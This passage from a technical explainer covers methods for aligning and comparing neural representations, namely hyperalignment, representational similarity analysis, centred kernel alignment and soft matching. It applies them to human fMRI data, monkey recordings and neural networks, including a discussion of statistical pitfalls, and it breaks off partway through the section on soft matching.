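The two people's responses look different when compared voxel by voxel: across the three stimuli, their first voxels correlate at 0.5 and their second voxels at −0.5. But the distances between patterns are the same in both people: A and B are √2 apart, and C is 1 away from each. A quarter turn, which takes (x, y) to (−y, x), converts person 1's patterns into person 2's exactly. The same turn also predicts responses to new stimuli. If a fourth stimulus evokes (2, 1) in person 1, it should evoke (−1, 2) in person 2.

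Real data never match exactly, so the researcher looks for the rotation that brings them closest. Let X and Y be the two people's response matrices, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each voxel. The problem is to choose the matrix R that minimises

‖XR − Y‖², subject to RᵀR = I

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The condition on R allows only rotations and reflections, which leave the distances between patterns unchanged. Statisticians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and Peter Schönemann published the general solution in 1966. Expanding the square gives

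‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first two terms don't depend on R, so the best rotation is the one that makes the trace as large as possible. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, which for XᵀY is

XᵀY = U S Vᵀ

Here U and V are orthogonal matrices (rotations or reflections), and S is diagonal with entries s_k that are never negative. Substituting this and reordering the product inside the trace gives

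tr(RᵀXᵀY) = Σ_k s_k Z_kk, with Z = VᵀRᵀU

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity matrix, which means that

R = UVᵀ

In the example, XᵀY has rows (−1, 2) and (−2, 1). Its singular values are 3 and 1, so the largest possible trace is their sum, 4. Both ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖² are also 4, so the remaining distance is 4 + 4 − 2 × 4 = 0. The matrix UVᵀ is the quarter turn.

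### From two people to a common space

To align a whole group, Haxby and colleagues go through the data three times. In the first pass, they take one person as the reference, rotate a second person's data onto it and average the two. They rotate a third person onto that average, update it, and continue until they have included everyone. In the second pass, they rotate each person onto the final average from the first pass and compute a new average. In the third, they rotate each person onto the new average and keep the resulting matrix R_i for person i. The procedure aims to make

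Σ_i ‖X_i R_i − M‖²

small, where M is the group's average response in the common space.

Each axis of this space is a weighted mixture of voxels, and the weights differ from person to person. Each column of R_i gives the weights for one axis across person i's cortex. The transpose, R_iᵀ, maps patterns from the common space back to that person's voxels. Finally, a principal component analysis finds the directions along which the average responses vary most, so the researcher can drop the rest.

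### Raiders of the Lost Ark

Haxby and colleagues scanned 21 people while they watched all of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, which gave 2,205 time points. The researchers analysed 1,000 voxels, 500 per hemisphere, in the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain where activity patterns distinguish faces, animals and objects.

If the alignment works, a computer should be able to identify what one person is seeing from other people's responses. The researchers calculated rotations from responses to one half of the film and applied them to responses to the other half. They then compared a person's response to each 18-second segment with the others' average responses to that segment and to more than 1,000 other segments. An identification counted as correct only if the right segment was the best match.

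Next, the researchers calculated rotations from the whole film and applied them to separate experiments. Ten of the participants had looked at still pictures of human, monkey and dog faces, houses, chairs and shoes, and the other 11 had looked at pictures of six animal species. A classifier was trained on the category responses of all but one person in a group, then tested on the person left out. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on each person's own data.

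| Test | Chance | Others' data, anatomical alignment | Others' data, hyperalignment | Others' data, 35 shared dimensions | Person's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film segments | under 1% | 32.0% | 70.6% | 68.3% | – |
| Faces and objects (7 categories) | 14.3% | 44.6% | 63.9% | 64.8% | 63.2% |
| Animal species (6) | 16.7% | 37.4% | 68.0% | 67.6% | 68.9% |

The results for still pictures are more impressive because the researchers calculated the rotations from responses to the film, while the pictures came from different experiments. They also repeated the alignment after removing every scene with a monkey, dog, insect or bird, along with the 30 seconds that followed. Accuracy hardly changed, so the alignment worked even when the film didn't show the same things as the pictures.

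For faces and objects, the classifier that used other people's data had 441 training examples from nine people, while the one that used a person's own data had 49. The extra data could have made up for real differences between people, so the last column isn't enough to conclude that the aligned brains are interchangeable. Haxby and colleagues acknowledge that more data from each person would improve the individual classifiers and might reveal differences between people.

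Accuracy kept rising beyond 20 shared dimensions, and 35 did about as well as all 1,000. The narrower experiments needed only 12 dimensions for faces and objects and nine for animals. Neither of these smaller sets worked well on the other experiment or on the film. The figure of 35 therefore depends on the stimuli and tests, and isn't a count of the things this part of the cortex represents.

The common space also contains the contrasts that localizers use. The difference between responses to faces and to objects is a single direction in it. When the researchers projected other people's face responses into a new person's brain, the predicted face area closely matched the one located by that person's own scans. But a later essay from the same group, *Hyperalignment*, reports that this direction accounts for only 7% of the variance in responses to the film, compared with 58% for all 35 dimensions.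 A face localizer therefore finds a real area, but it doesn't capture most of what varies in the region when people watch something more complicated than still pictures.

### Covering the whole cortex

Applying one rotation to the entire cortex could mix signals from opposite ends of the brain, so researchers usually calculate a separate rotation for each of many small, overlapping patches, called searchlights. Van Uden, Nastase and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space*, centred a disc with a radius of 20 mm on every location on the cortical surface, with about 610 locations per disc on average. They calculated a rotation for each disc, then added the overlapping matrices into one large matrix per hemisphere, in which most entries are zero.

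Information can move only between locations that share a disc. A disc with a 20 mm radius could accommodate the 30 mm shift in Nelson's parietal cortex, but not an island of a network in a distant part of the brain. A 10 mm radius would be too small for the shift, but *Effects of connectivity hyperalignment (CHA) on estimated brain network properties* uses it because larger discs are slower and bring little improvement on average.

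The combined matrix in the searchlight version is no longer a true rotation, so it can change the distances between a person's patterns within a fixed region. It does this by bringing in signals from neighbouring tissue and moving others out. According to *Hyperalignment*, this raised the correlation of pattern distances across people by 46% to 75%. Anatomical alignment must therefore often compare patches of cortex that don't quite correspond.

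Van Uden and colleagues used hyperalignment to predict brain responses to a nature documentary. Eighteen people watched about an hour of it, and the researchers labelled the animals, actions, objects and scenery on screen. They converted each label into 300 numbers that reflect how the word is used in a large body of news text. They then trained a regression model to predict activity at each location in the cortex from these numbers.

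For each participant, they mapped the other 17 people's responses into that person's brain and trained the model on the average. This model predicted the person's responses to a quarter of the documentary left out of training better than a model trained on the person's own data. Averaging 17 people's responses reduces noise, so the group model again had better training data than the individual one. But the average is useful only if the response patterns line up across people, and with anatomical alignment alone, the predictions lost spatial detail.

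### Alignment without a shared film

Standard hyperalignment matches recordings moment by moment, so all participants must see or hear the same thing. *MindAligner* (2025) points out that this excludes datasets in which participants saw different pictures, and proposes a model that learns the mapping without shared stimuli.

An older solution is to align connectivity instead of responses. Each row of X_i then represents another part of the brain and contains that part's correlation with every location in the patch. The rest of the calculation is the same. Connectivity doesn't depend on a common timeline, so researchers can use resting-state scans or scans of people watching different films.

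*Hyperalignment* compares response hyperalignment and connectivity hyperalignment on the same film data. The connectivity profiles of matching locations correlated across people at 0.15 with anatomical alignment, 0.58 with response hyperalignment and 0.67 with connectivity hyperalignment. When film segments were identified from small patches of cortex, accuracy was 1.0% with anatomical alignment, 13.7% with response hyperalignment and 10.4% with connectivity hyperalignment. Each version works best on the kind of data it aligns, but most of the improvement carries over to the other kind. According to the essay, nobody has yet established how well an alignment from resting scans works for a wide range of stimuli.

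### The shared response model

Haxby and colleagues matched all the dimensions first and discarded most of them afterwards. The shared response model, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model*, looks for a small number of shared dimensions from the start. In the notation used above, it approximates each person's data as

X_i ≈ S W_iᵀ, with W_iᵀW_i = I

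S is now the shared response, with a row for each time point and a column for each of k dimensions. W_i has a row for each of the person's voxels and maps the k dimensions onto them. The researcher chooses k in advance, usually far below the number of voxels.

The model matches activity only within these k dimensions, so it is less likely to fit noise. But it distorts the distances between a person's patterns, because it leaves out whatever the shared response can't explain. That remainder, X_i − S W_iᵀ, can be informative. Chen and colleagues found that removing the shared response made differences between groups of people easier to detect.

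### What differs after alignment

Hyperalignment divides individual differences into two parts. The matrix R_i describes a person's layout, meaning where in the cortex each shared dimension appears. The remainder, X_i R_i − M, is how the person's responses still differ from the group's after correcting for layout. It could reflect differences in what the brain represents, but it also contains all the noise.

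To find out how much of the difference remaining after alignment is noise, researchers can measure how similar each pair of people is in one set of data and check whether the same pairs are similar in another. *Hyperalignment* reports that, in such a test, alignment made the differences between people smaller but more repeatable in 82% of searchlights. Most of the gain came from fine-scale patterns, and differences in these patterns also predicted general intelligence better than coarse differences did. Random noise would not repeat across data sets, but a stable habit, such as getting drowsy in the scanner, could.

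Feilong, Nastase and colleagues (2023), in *The individualized neural tuning model*, built a model of each person from the same ingredients. It represents person p's data as

B_p ≈ S T_p

S describes how the film changes over time, in terms of features that everyone shares, and T_p describes how strongly each location in the person's cortex responds to each feature. S changes with the film but T_p doesn't, so researchers can estimate a person's T_p from one film and use it to predict their responses to another, if other people have seen the second one.

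Researchers calculated T_p separately from two parts of a film. Estimates from the two parts correlated at 0.80 when they came from the same person and 0.54 when they came from different people in one dataset, and at 0.78 and 0.50 in a second. Matching each estimate to the most similar one from the other part identified every participant correctly.

The model also predicted where each person's cortex responds selectively to faces, using only film data from that person and face localizer scans from others. The predicted maps correlated with the person's own localizer maps at 0.62 in the first dataset and 0.72 in the second. Repeating the full four-run localizer would be expected to give correlations of about 0.61 and 0.76, so the prediction was roughly as good as a second localizer.

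For many of the tests, 10 to 20 minutes of film was enough for good performance, though more data continued to help. Precise mapping from resting scans usually takes 40 minutes or more. The model needs less scanning partly because it draws on other people's data, as methods that use a group atlas as a prior do. It also has a similar weakness, since it builds every response from features found in the group and can't represent a response whose timing is unlike anyone else's.

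Feilong and colleagues replaced the rotation with a regression that can stretch and shrink as well as turn. This lets T_p capture differences in information as well as layout, but it mixes the two. A researcher would need a further analysis to tell whether two people differ in where they process faces or in how they distinguish one face from another.

### Why the stimuli must vary

A single stimulus can't determine how to align two people's responses. If the two people in the earlier example had seen only stimulus A, the researcher would know that (1, 0) in person 1 corresponds to (0, 1) in person 2. A quarter turn fits this, but so does swapping the two voxels, which is a reflection and therefore also allowed. For stimulus B, the quarter turn predicts (−1, 0) in person 2, while the swap predicts the opposite response, (1, 0).

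Haxby and colleagues found the same problem in real data. When they aligned people using only the pictures of faces and objects, accuracy on those pictures was 62.9%, almost as high as when they used the film, but accuracy on film segments fell from 65.8% to 17.6%. Aligning the other group on animal pictures improved the classification of animals from 68.0% to 76.2%, but accuracy on film segments fell from 74.9% to 28.3%.

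Both scores for film segments are below the 32.0% average for anatomical alignment across all participants. A rotation based on too few stimuli may therefore be worse than no rotation when a researcher applies it to other stimuli. Showing participants enough variety also takes time, and accuracy reached its maximum only with about 85 minutes of the film.

A film isn't necessarily the best choice for every study, as the result for animals shows. In *A framework for functional alignment applications in cognitive neuroscience*, DuPre (2022) tested several kinds of alignment data and stressed that they should match the data the researcher wants to analyse.

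### Fitting noise

A rotation in n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2 free parameters, or 124,750 for 500 voxels. Searchlights are smaller, but their alignment is still flexible. In *A computational model of shared fine-scale structure in the human connectome*, each searchlight needed about 28,000 or 57,000 parameters, depending on the dataset.

With this much freedom, a rotation can make unrelated data look alike. Suppose two people's recordings were pure independent noise, each with 500 voxels and 2,205 time points, like one hemisphere in the film study. The best rotation would still make them correlate at about 0.4. With only 500 time points, the correlation would be about 0.75. In both cases, applying the same rotation to new data would give a correlation close to zero.

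High similarity in the data used for alignment is therefore not evidence that the method works. All the accuracy figures above come from data that was not used for alignment. But testing on the other half of the same film is fairly lenient, because both halves contain similar material. DuPre argues for testing on unrelated tasks, as Haxby and colleagues did with still pictures.

Scores may also improve because mixing neighbouring voxels smooths the data, which can make different brains look more alike. DuPre tested this by smoothing anatomically aligned data, but classification across people didn't improve.

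### Losing track of single voxels

Rotating the whole common space by any amount doesn't change how well people's data match, so the individual axes have no meaning of their own. *Procrustes-based distances for exploring between-matrices similarity* (2023) attributes the method's low interpretability to this lack of a unique solution. A further ambiguity arises when a scan has fewer time points than voxels, because some singular values of XᵀY are then zero and several different rotations fit the data equally well.

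*Hyperalignment* argues that brains should be matched by the relationships between their response patterns, not by single voxels. On this view, those relationships carry the information and are similar across brains, while the response of an individual voxel or neuron is secondary and can vary. A good fit between rotated brains is consistent with this view but can't establish it, because the method preserves distances between patterns and ignores voxel identity by design. Whether a rotation is the right kind of mapping is a separate question, and it is important for AI models because their individual neurons may matter.

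A more practical reply is to favour rotations that keep nearby voxels together. *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information* (2022) does this with a statistical prior. In outline, it calculates R from the singular value decomposition of

XᵀY + cF

instead of XᵀY, where F has larger entries for pairs of voxels that are close together in the brain and c sets how much that closeness counts. In four fMRI studies, this version classified responses across people more accurately than standard hyperalignment, and its results were easier to interpret. A voxel's position therefore contains useful information that a pure rotation throws away.

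*Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks for interparticipant alignment of imaging data* reports that an equal blend of anatomical and functional alignment gave more accurate classification than either alone. However, the blend was no more accurate than a smooth warp guided by connectivity and other brain maps, similar to the one Glasser and colleagues used. Some of hyperalignment's advantage over anatomical alignment may therefore depend on comparing it with a warp that uses only the brain's folds. Adding the blend on top of the connectivity-guided warp improved accuracy further, so smooth warping doesn't capture everything.

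### How alignment methods compare

Most evidence for hyperalignment comes from the group that invented it. Bazeille, DuPre and colleagues (2021) compared five methods on four public datasets in *An empirical evaluation of functional alignment using inter-subject decoding*. They aligned pairs of people using one set of data, then tested whether a classifier trained on some people could recognise what others were doing in a different task.

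Functional alignment generally improved accuracy, and the best methods recovered about half of the signal that anatomical alignment alone loses. This benefit is clear but smaller than the film study's results suggest, where hyperalignment did as well as classifiers trained on the person's own data. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Haxby and colleagues studied one visual region and aligned everyone to a group average, while Bazeille and colleagues covered more tasks and the whole brain.

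For whole-brain alignment, dividing the cortex into separate pieces and aligning each one was more accurate and much faster than using overlapping searchlights. The largest gains came from the shared response model and from optimal transport, which distributes the signal from each voxel over functionally similar voxels in the other brain. The comparison wasn't entirely neutral, since Bazeille had helped introduce optimal transport for this purpose two years earlier. *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding* (2026) reports better alignments than earlier methods from a version of optimal transport that takes the geometry of the cortex into account.

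The best method also depends on the task. Michalke (2025), in *Functional Inter Subject Alignment Outperforms Anatomical Alignment*, trained classifiers to distinguish brain responses to function words, such as "the", from responses to content words. Accuracy was 50.8% with anatomical alignment, compared with 50% for guessing. Hyperalignment reached 61.1%, and two methods that look for shared components both reached about 64%. The small gap between hyperalignment and the other two methods may partly reflect differences in how they were tested.

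## What can be compared without matching parts, as representational similarity analysis does?

Hyperalignment has to find a rotation before it can compare two brains. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) skips that step. It compares the distances between response patterns, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so it works even on systems whose parts have nothing in common, such as human voxels and the units of an AI model. It has four steps:

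1. Present the same stimuli to both systems and record each system's response pattern to each stimulus.
2. Within each system, compute how different the patterns are for every pair of stimuli.
3. Enter these numbers in a table with a row and a column for each stimulus. This table is the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM).
4. Correlate the two systems' RDMs, counting each pair of stimuli once.

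If D_ij is the distance between stimuli i and j in one system and E_ij the distance in the other, the result is

score = corr(D_ij, E_ij) over all pairs i < j

The two people with two voxels each both have this matrix:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | √2 | 1 |
| B | √2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Their score is therefore 1, and nobody had to find the quarter turn that links them.

### What the comparison ignores

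Adding one fixed pattern to every response leaves ordinary (Euclidean) distances unchanged, as a rotation does. Correlating the distance matrices also removes overall scale, so two systems still get a perfect score if one's distances are all twice the other's. Many researchers correlate the ranks of the distances instead, so only their order matters.

RSA doesn't show which voxel or direction in one system corresponds to which in the other. If two matrices of Euclidean distances were identical, some rotation and shift would map one set of patterns onto the other, but the researcher would still have to calculate it. RSA alone can't predict one person's response to a new stimulus from another person's, as hyperalignment can.

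The choice of distance also changes what the comparison ignores. Neuroscientists often use the correlation distance, 1 − r, where r is the correlation between two patterns across voxels. It ignores how strong each pattern is, but it can change when the same pattern is added to every response. For example, the patterns (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) have a correlation distance of 2, the maximum. Adding (10, 0, −10) to both gives (11, 0, −11) and (9, 0, −9), whose correlation distance is 0. The Euclidean distance is 2√2 in both cases.

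### Monkeys and people

Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, used RSA to compare humans and monkeys in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects. They point out that neurons can't be matched one to one even between two people, because people have different numbers of neurons. The instruments also differed between the species. The monkey data were electrode recordings from 674 neurons in two animals, and the human data were fMRI scans of four people, limited to the 316 voxels that responded most to objects in separate runs.

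Humans and monkeys saw the same 92 pictures of isolated objects, which make 4,186 pairs. Across these pairs, the human and monkey distances correlated at 0.49. In both species, a clustering algorithm that was given no category labels separated animate from inanimate objects, with faces and bodies forming smaller clusters among the animate ones.

A correlation like this could arise even if the two species shared only the division between animate and inanimate objects. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within categories. The correlation was 0.51 among animate objects, 0.20 among inanimate ones and 0.66 among pictures of humans. The match goes beyond this division, although it is weak for inanimate objects.

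The correlation between the species for individual faces was −0.05 among human faces and 0.12 among animal faces, and neither differed significantly from zero. Each set had only 12 pictures, so the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The species may also really differ, since human faces produced more distinct patterns in people than in monkeys.

Simple visual resemblance doesn't easily explain the clusters. In human inferior temporal cortex, pairs of pictures that crossed the animate–inanimate boundary ranked 36 percentile points further apart than pairs on the same side. In early visual cortex, the difference was only 2 to 7 points, depending on how many voxels the researchers included. Several models of simple visual features, including a model of V1, didn't produce the clusters. Humans and monkeys agreed least on the pictures of an eggplant and the back of a head, the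 only two the human participants had called ambiguous.

### One person's own matrix

Kriegeskorte and colleagues averaged the four people's matrices, which hides the differences between them. Charest, Kievit and colleagues kept the matrices separate in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity* (2014). Their participants saw unfamiliar pictures and photos from their own lives (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, *Do you see what I see*, 2014). They also judged how similar the objects were to one another.

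Each person was scanned on two days. Their matrices were stable across the two days and differed from other people's, in both early visual cortex and inferior temporal cortex. Distances in inferior temporal cortex predicted the similarity judgements in general. For personally meaningful objects, they also predicted the part of a person's judgements that other people didn't share.

This is good evidence that some differences between people's matrices matter for perception, because scan noise wouldn't predict what someone says about their own photos. The result may not extend to objects a person has no history with. But a later study of two memory-related regions near the hippocampus, *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities*, also found a personal component. It compared pictures from the same category and tested whether each person's brain patterns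 matched their own judgements better than someone else's.

### How high can a score go?

Noise in brain data limits how well any model can predict it, so a score means little until the researcher knows the highest score they could expect. Neuroscientists estimate this limit, the noise ceiling, from the agreement between people. For the lower bound, they correlate each person's matrix with the average of everyone else's, then take the mean over N people:

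lower bound = (1/N) Σ_i corr(D_i, average of D_j over all j ≠ i)

A model that scores below the lower bound fails to capture something that people's brains share. The upper bound compares person i with the average of all N people, including person i, so it is too high, and much too high in a small sample. Three matrices of pure noise would each correlate at about 0.58 (1/√3) with their own average. In one dataset with three people, the upper bound for V1 was 0.572, and it was still 0.548 after the researcher shuffled the picture labels, so nearly all of it came from comparing people with themselves. The lower bound was 0.051 and fell to zero after shuffling.

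Both bounds also treat stable individual differences as noise. Charest and colleagues' participants each had a personal component that repeated across days, but a model that captured one person's component would score no higher for it when compared with the group.

Researchers usually want their conclusions to apply to new stimuli as well as new people, but a standard t-test across participants covers only new people who see the same stimuli. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, simulated two models that were equally good over 1,000 stimuli, then simulated experiments with smaller random samples of those stimuli. In any given sample, one model will be slightly better by luck. Tests that did not account for the choice of stimuli gave false positives in up to 60% of simulated experiments with 40 people, although the intended error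 rate was 5%. Adding people made the problem worse because it made the estimate of the lucky difference more precise.

The remedy is to resample the stimuli too. The researcher draws a new set of the same size from the original stimuli, allowing repeats, drops any pair that consists of a stimulus and itself, recalculates the score, and repeats the process many times. The pairs should not be treated as independent observations, because in a set of 92 pictures every picture appears in 91 pairs.

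Resampling people and stimuli together counts the measurement noise three times. If p, s and n are the variances due to people, stimuli and noise, resampling only people gives about p + n, resampling only stimuli gives s + n, and resampling both gives p + s + 3n. Schütt and colleagues therefore combine the three estimates:

2[(p + n) + (s + n)] − (p + s + 3n) = p + s + n

which is the variance the researcher wants.

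### An untrained network and human V1

A recent dispute about AI models and the visual system shows how much these details matter. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (Leutenegger, 2026) trained a small image-recognition network with each of four learning rules, using five random seeds for each. It compared these networks and untrained, randomly weighted versions to brain scans of three people who had seen 720 photos. This is the dataset with the lower bound of 0.051.

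In the April study, the untrained network came closest to V1, with a score of 0.053. The network trained by backpropagation, the standard method, scored 0.022. The untrained network was the only network to reach the lower bound, but a model with a single number for each photo, its brightness, also reached it, scoring 0.054. The untrained network's advantage disappeared when the photos were the same size as the training images. These results are therefore weak evidence that a network's architecture explains early vision better than what it learns.

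The choice of photos affected the results more than the choice of seed, so adding more seeds wouldn't have settled whether the untrained or the standard network was closer to the brain. In inferior temporal cortex, the scores for each type of network had a standard deviation of 0.002 or less across seeds. Resampling the photos gave a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.004 for the difference between the untrained and the standard network, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.005.

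The V1 result didn't hold up on reanalysis. Leutenegger's *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) reanalysed the scans in 28 ways, varying the distance measure and how it normalised the voxels and network units. The untrained network was clearly ahead in 5 analyses and clearly behind in 9, and the other 14 were inconclusive. In a second dataset of eight people and 515 photos, none of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained network when Leutenegger prepared the scans in the standard way.

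The cause was the weakness of correlation distance described above. The voxels' average responses form a fixed pattern that is present in the response to every photo. If the researcher doesn't subtract this pattern, any two photos that drive V1 strongly will seem alike. The matrix then mostly reflects how strongly V1 responds to each photo, which depends on the photo's contrast. Response strength also dominated the untrained network's matrix, even more than it did the trained network's.

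Subtracting the fixed pattern from the first dataset cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Leaving it in the second dataset produced a lead of 0.116, in all eight people, as Leutenegger had predicted before loading the data. Correcting for response strength removed this lead. When Leutenegger used regression to predict each voxel's response from each network's units, the trained network led in both datasets. The case for the untrained network is therefore weak, although it still led in the first dataset with Euclidean distance, which a fixed pattern doesn't affect.

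### Different features, same matrix

Better statistics can't fix a problem with the stimuli. Suppose one system sorts objects by how shiny they are and another by shape. If the stimuli are balloons, light bulbs and dogs, both systems will place the balloons and bulbs close together and far from the dogs, because balloons and bulbs are both shiny and round. The two matrices will agree, although the systems respond to different properties.

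Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a mimic effect and produced it deliberately. They trained one network to classify ordinary photos in ten categories. For a second network, they added to each photo a single coloured pixel whose position revealed the photo's category. This network learned to rely on the pixel, classifying photos perfectly when it was present but little better than guessing when it was absent.

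The researchers placed the pixels so that categories the first network treated as similar had pixels close together. On photos with these pixels, the two networks' matrices matched almost as well as those of two normally trained networks. When the researchers arranged the pixels differently, the matrices matched much less closely, though the second network still used only the pixel.

They then repeated the experiment with recordings from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, using small patches instead of pixels. A network that relied entirely on the patches matched the monkeys' matrix as well as a network trained normally on photos did.

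These cases were artificial, because the monkeys never saw the patches and Dujmović and colleagues chose the positions using the matrix they wanted to imitate. They argue that similar confounds are likely in ordinary picture sets, because categories are nested. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and differ from aeroplanes in all three, so systems that use different properties can still produce similar matrices. The pictures that Kriegeskorte and colleagues used have this kind of structure. The matches they found within categories are harder to explain this way than the overall figure of 0.49, but a property that varies within a category could still be a confound.

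Researchers can statistically remove a confound from the matrices, but only if they have thought of it. They can also choose stimuli that separate the candidate properties, such as a matt balloon or a shiny model of a dog. In Dujmović and colleagues' experiments, the scores dropped sharply on photos without the pixel, which was enough to reveal the difference. A high score on one set of stimuli is therefore weaker evidence than a high score on several sets in which different properties occur together.

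This pitfall affects how people describe AI models. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* notes that researchers often call networks with high RSA scores good models of biological vision, even though these networks don't explain most results from psychological experiments on vision.

### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers who compare AI models with each other often use a close relative of RSA, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be the two networks' activity matrices, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, after subtracting each unit's mean. Multiplying X by its transpose gives K = XXᵀ, whose entry K_ij is large if stimuli i and j evoke similar activity. L = YYᵀ is the same for the other network. In the common linear version,

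CKA = Σ_ij K_ij L_ij / √(Σ_ij K_ij² × Σ_ij L_ij²)

CKA lies between 0 and 1. K contains the same information as a matrix of Euclidean distances, because the squared distance between stimuli i and j is K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij. CKA therefore ignores rotation, shift and overall scale, and is exactly 1 for the two people with two voxels each. Subtracting each unit's mean also removes the fixed pattern that distorted the V1 comparison.

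Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a good similarity measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and largely insensitive to those that don't. They used this standard to compare CKA with two other measures. The Procrustes distance is the difference that remains between two representations after the best rotation, and PWCCA finds the combinations of units in each network that correlate most strongly with each other.

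The first test used pairs of 12-layer BERT language models that differed only in their random seed. Layer 7 of one model should be closer to layer 7 of the other than to a distant layer of its own model. PWCCA failed because it put the two seventh layers further apart than layer 7 and any other layer in the same model. CKA distinguished a change of seed from a shift of three layers, and the Procrustes distance distinguished it from a shift of four or five.

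In the second test, the researchers damaged a model's last layer by removing its principal components, the directions along which activity varies, starting with the smallest. For each measure, they noted when the damage produced a larger difference than a change of seed did, and how well a simple classifier could still identify a sentence's sentiment from what was left. The classifier's accuracy was 80% before any components were removed, and guessing gives 50%.

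| Measure | Components removed before the damage exceeded a change of seed | Sentiment accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA missed most of the damage because it gives so much weight to the largest components. If λ_k is the variance along component k, the CKA between a layer and a damaged copy of it is

√(Σ λ_k² over the components kept / Σ λ_k² over all components)

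Suppose a layer has one component with a variance of 10 and 100 components with a variance of 0.1 each. The small components hold half of the total variance, but removing all of them still gives a CKA of 0.995 between the original and reduced layers. The Procrustes distance, on a scale from 0 to 2, would be 0.59. A researcher who relied on CKA could conclude that two language models represent sentences almost identically even though one has lost information it needs.

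Ding and colleagues acknowledge that changing the seed sometimes affects performance, so a measure shouldn't always ignore it. In a stricter test, they used all 12 layers of ten models to check whether layers that a measure placed further from the best-performing one also differed more from it in accuracy. The Procrustes distance, which researchers had often overlooked, did consistently well across tests of this kind. In one set of models that behaved differently on unfamiliar data, no measure predicted the differences better than chance.

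### Same answers, same mechanism?

More recent work also judges similarity measures by what the networks do. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, ask how well the measures agree with comparisons of behaviour. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, use a benchmark with 14 architectures and seven datasets to test, among other things, whether networks that a measure rates as similar also have similar accuracy and outputs.

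Khandait and Gerken's own measures convert the similarities used in CKA into probabilities for a random walk from stimulus to stimulus. Several steps of the walk reveal coarser structure than one step does. To compare whole networks instead of single layers, the walk alternates between the first layer's probabilities and the second's at each step. It is then likely to link two stimuli only if some third stimulus is close to one of them in the first layer and to the other in the second. Similarities that appear in only one layer therefore count for less. These measures achieved the best results so far on accuracy and outputs, for both language and vision models.

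Such a measure could help a researcher predict which models will behave alike. But two networks can give the same answers for different reasons, as Dujmović and colleagues' networks did on photos with added pixels. A measure that rated them as similar would still pass the benchmark's test of outputs.

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* concludes that similarity measures such as RSA and CKA can't distinguish networks that share circuits from networks that only produce the same overall output. RSA and CKA arrange stimuli by the activity they evoke across all units, but one can also arrange the units by the stimuli to which they respond. The paper reports that the usual similarity measures barely change even when this second arrangement changes fundamentally, and that a small, unrepresentative group of units can be enough to make two systems look alike. If an interpretability researcher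 finds a circuit in one language model, a high CKA with a second model is therefore not enough to assume that the circuit is there too.

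## How flexible may a mapping between two systems be?

RSA and CKA always ignore rotation. A researcher who instead predicts one system's responses from another's has to decide which mappings to allow. The set of allowed mappings is called the transform class, and whether two systems match can depend on which class the researcher chooses. One class is stricter than another if it contains only some of the other's mappings.

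| Class, from strict to loose | What the mapping may do | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Pair each unit with one unit in the other system | The order of the units |
| Soft matching | Divide a unit's match among several units | Their order and number |
| Rotation | Turn or reflect all the axes together | Which axes the units lie on |
| Linear map | Also stretch, shrink or drop directions | Distances between patterns |
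| Nonlinear network | Compute almost any function of a pattern | Nearly everything except which information is present |

Every one-to-one matching is also a rotation or reflection, every rotation or reflection is a linear map, and a large enough nonlinear network can reproduce any linear map. Soft matching fits less neatly into this order from strict to flexible because, unlike a rotation, it can link systems of different sizes. It belongs near the strict end because it still compares single units.

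### Two units turned by 45 degrees

Suppose a system has one unit that responds to an object's size and another that responds to its brightness, both relative to the average. A second system has the same two-dimensional activity turned by 45 degrees:

y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2,  y₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

| Stimulus | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Bright | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
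| Small | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Dim | (0, −1) | (−0.71, −0.71) |

A rotation converts one column into the other exactly. The best one-to-one matching pairs the first unit with the first and the second with the second. The units in each pair correlate at 0.71, so each accounts for only half of its partner's variance.

Both results are correct, but they answer different questions. The two systems carry the same information, and a linear readout can extract the same things from each. But a researcher who found a size unit in system 1 would not find one in system 2.

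### Matching units when the numbers differ

One-to-one matching works only if both systems have the same number of units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, removed this limit. They give each system a total weight of 1, share it equally among the units, and let a unit split its share among several partners. The score is

score = max over P of Σ_ij P_ij corr(x_i, y_j)

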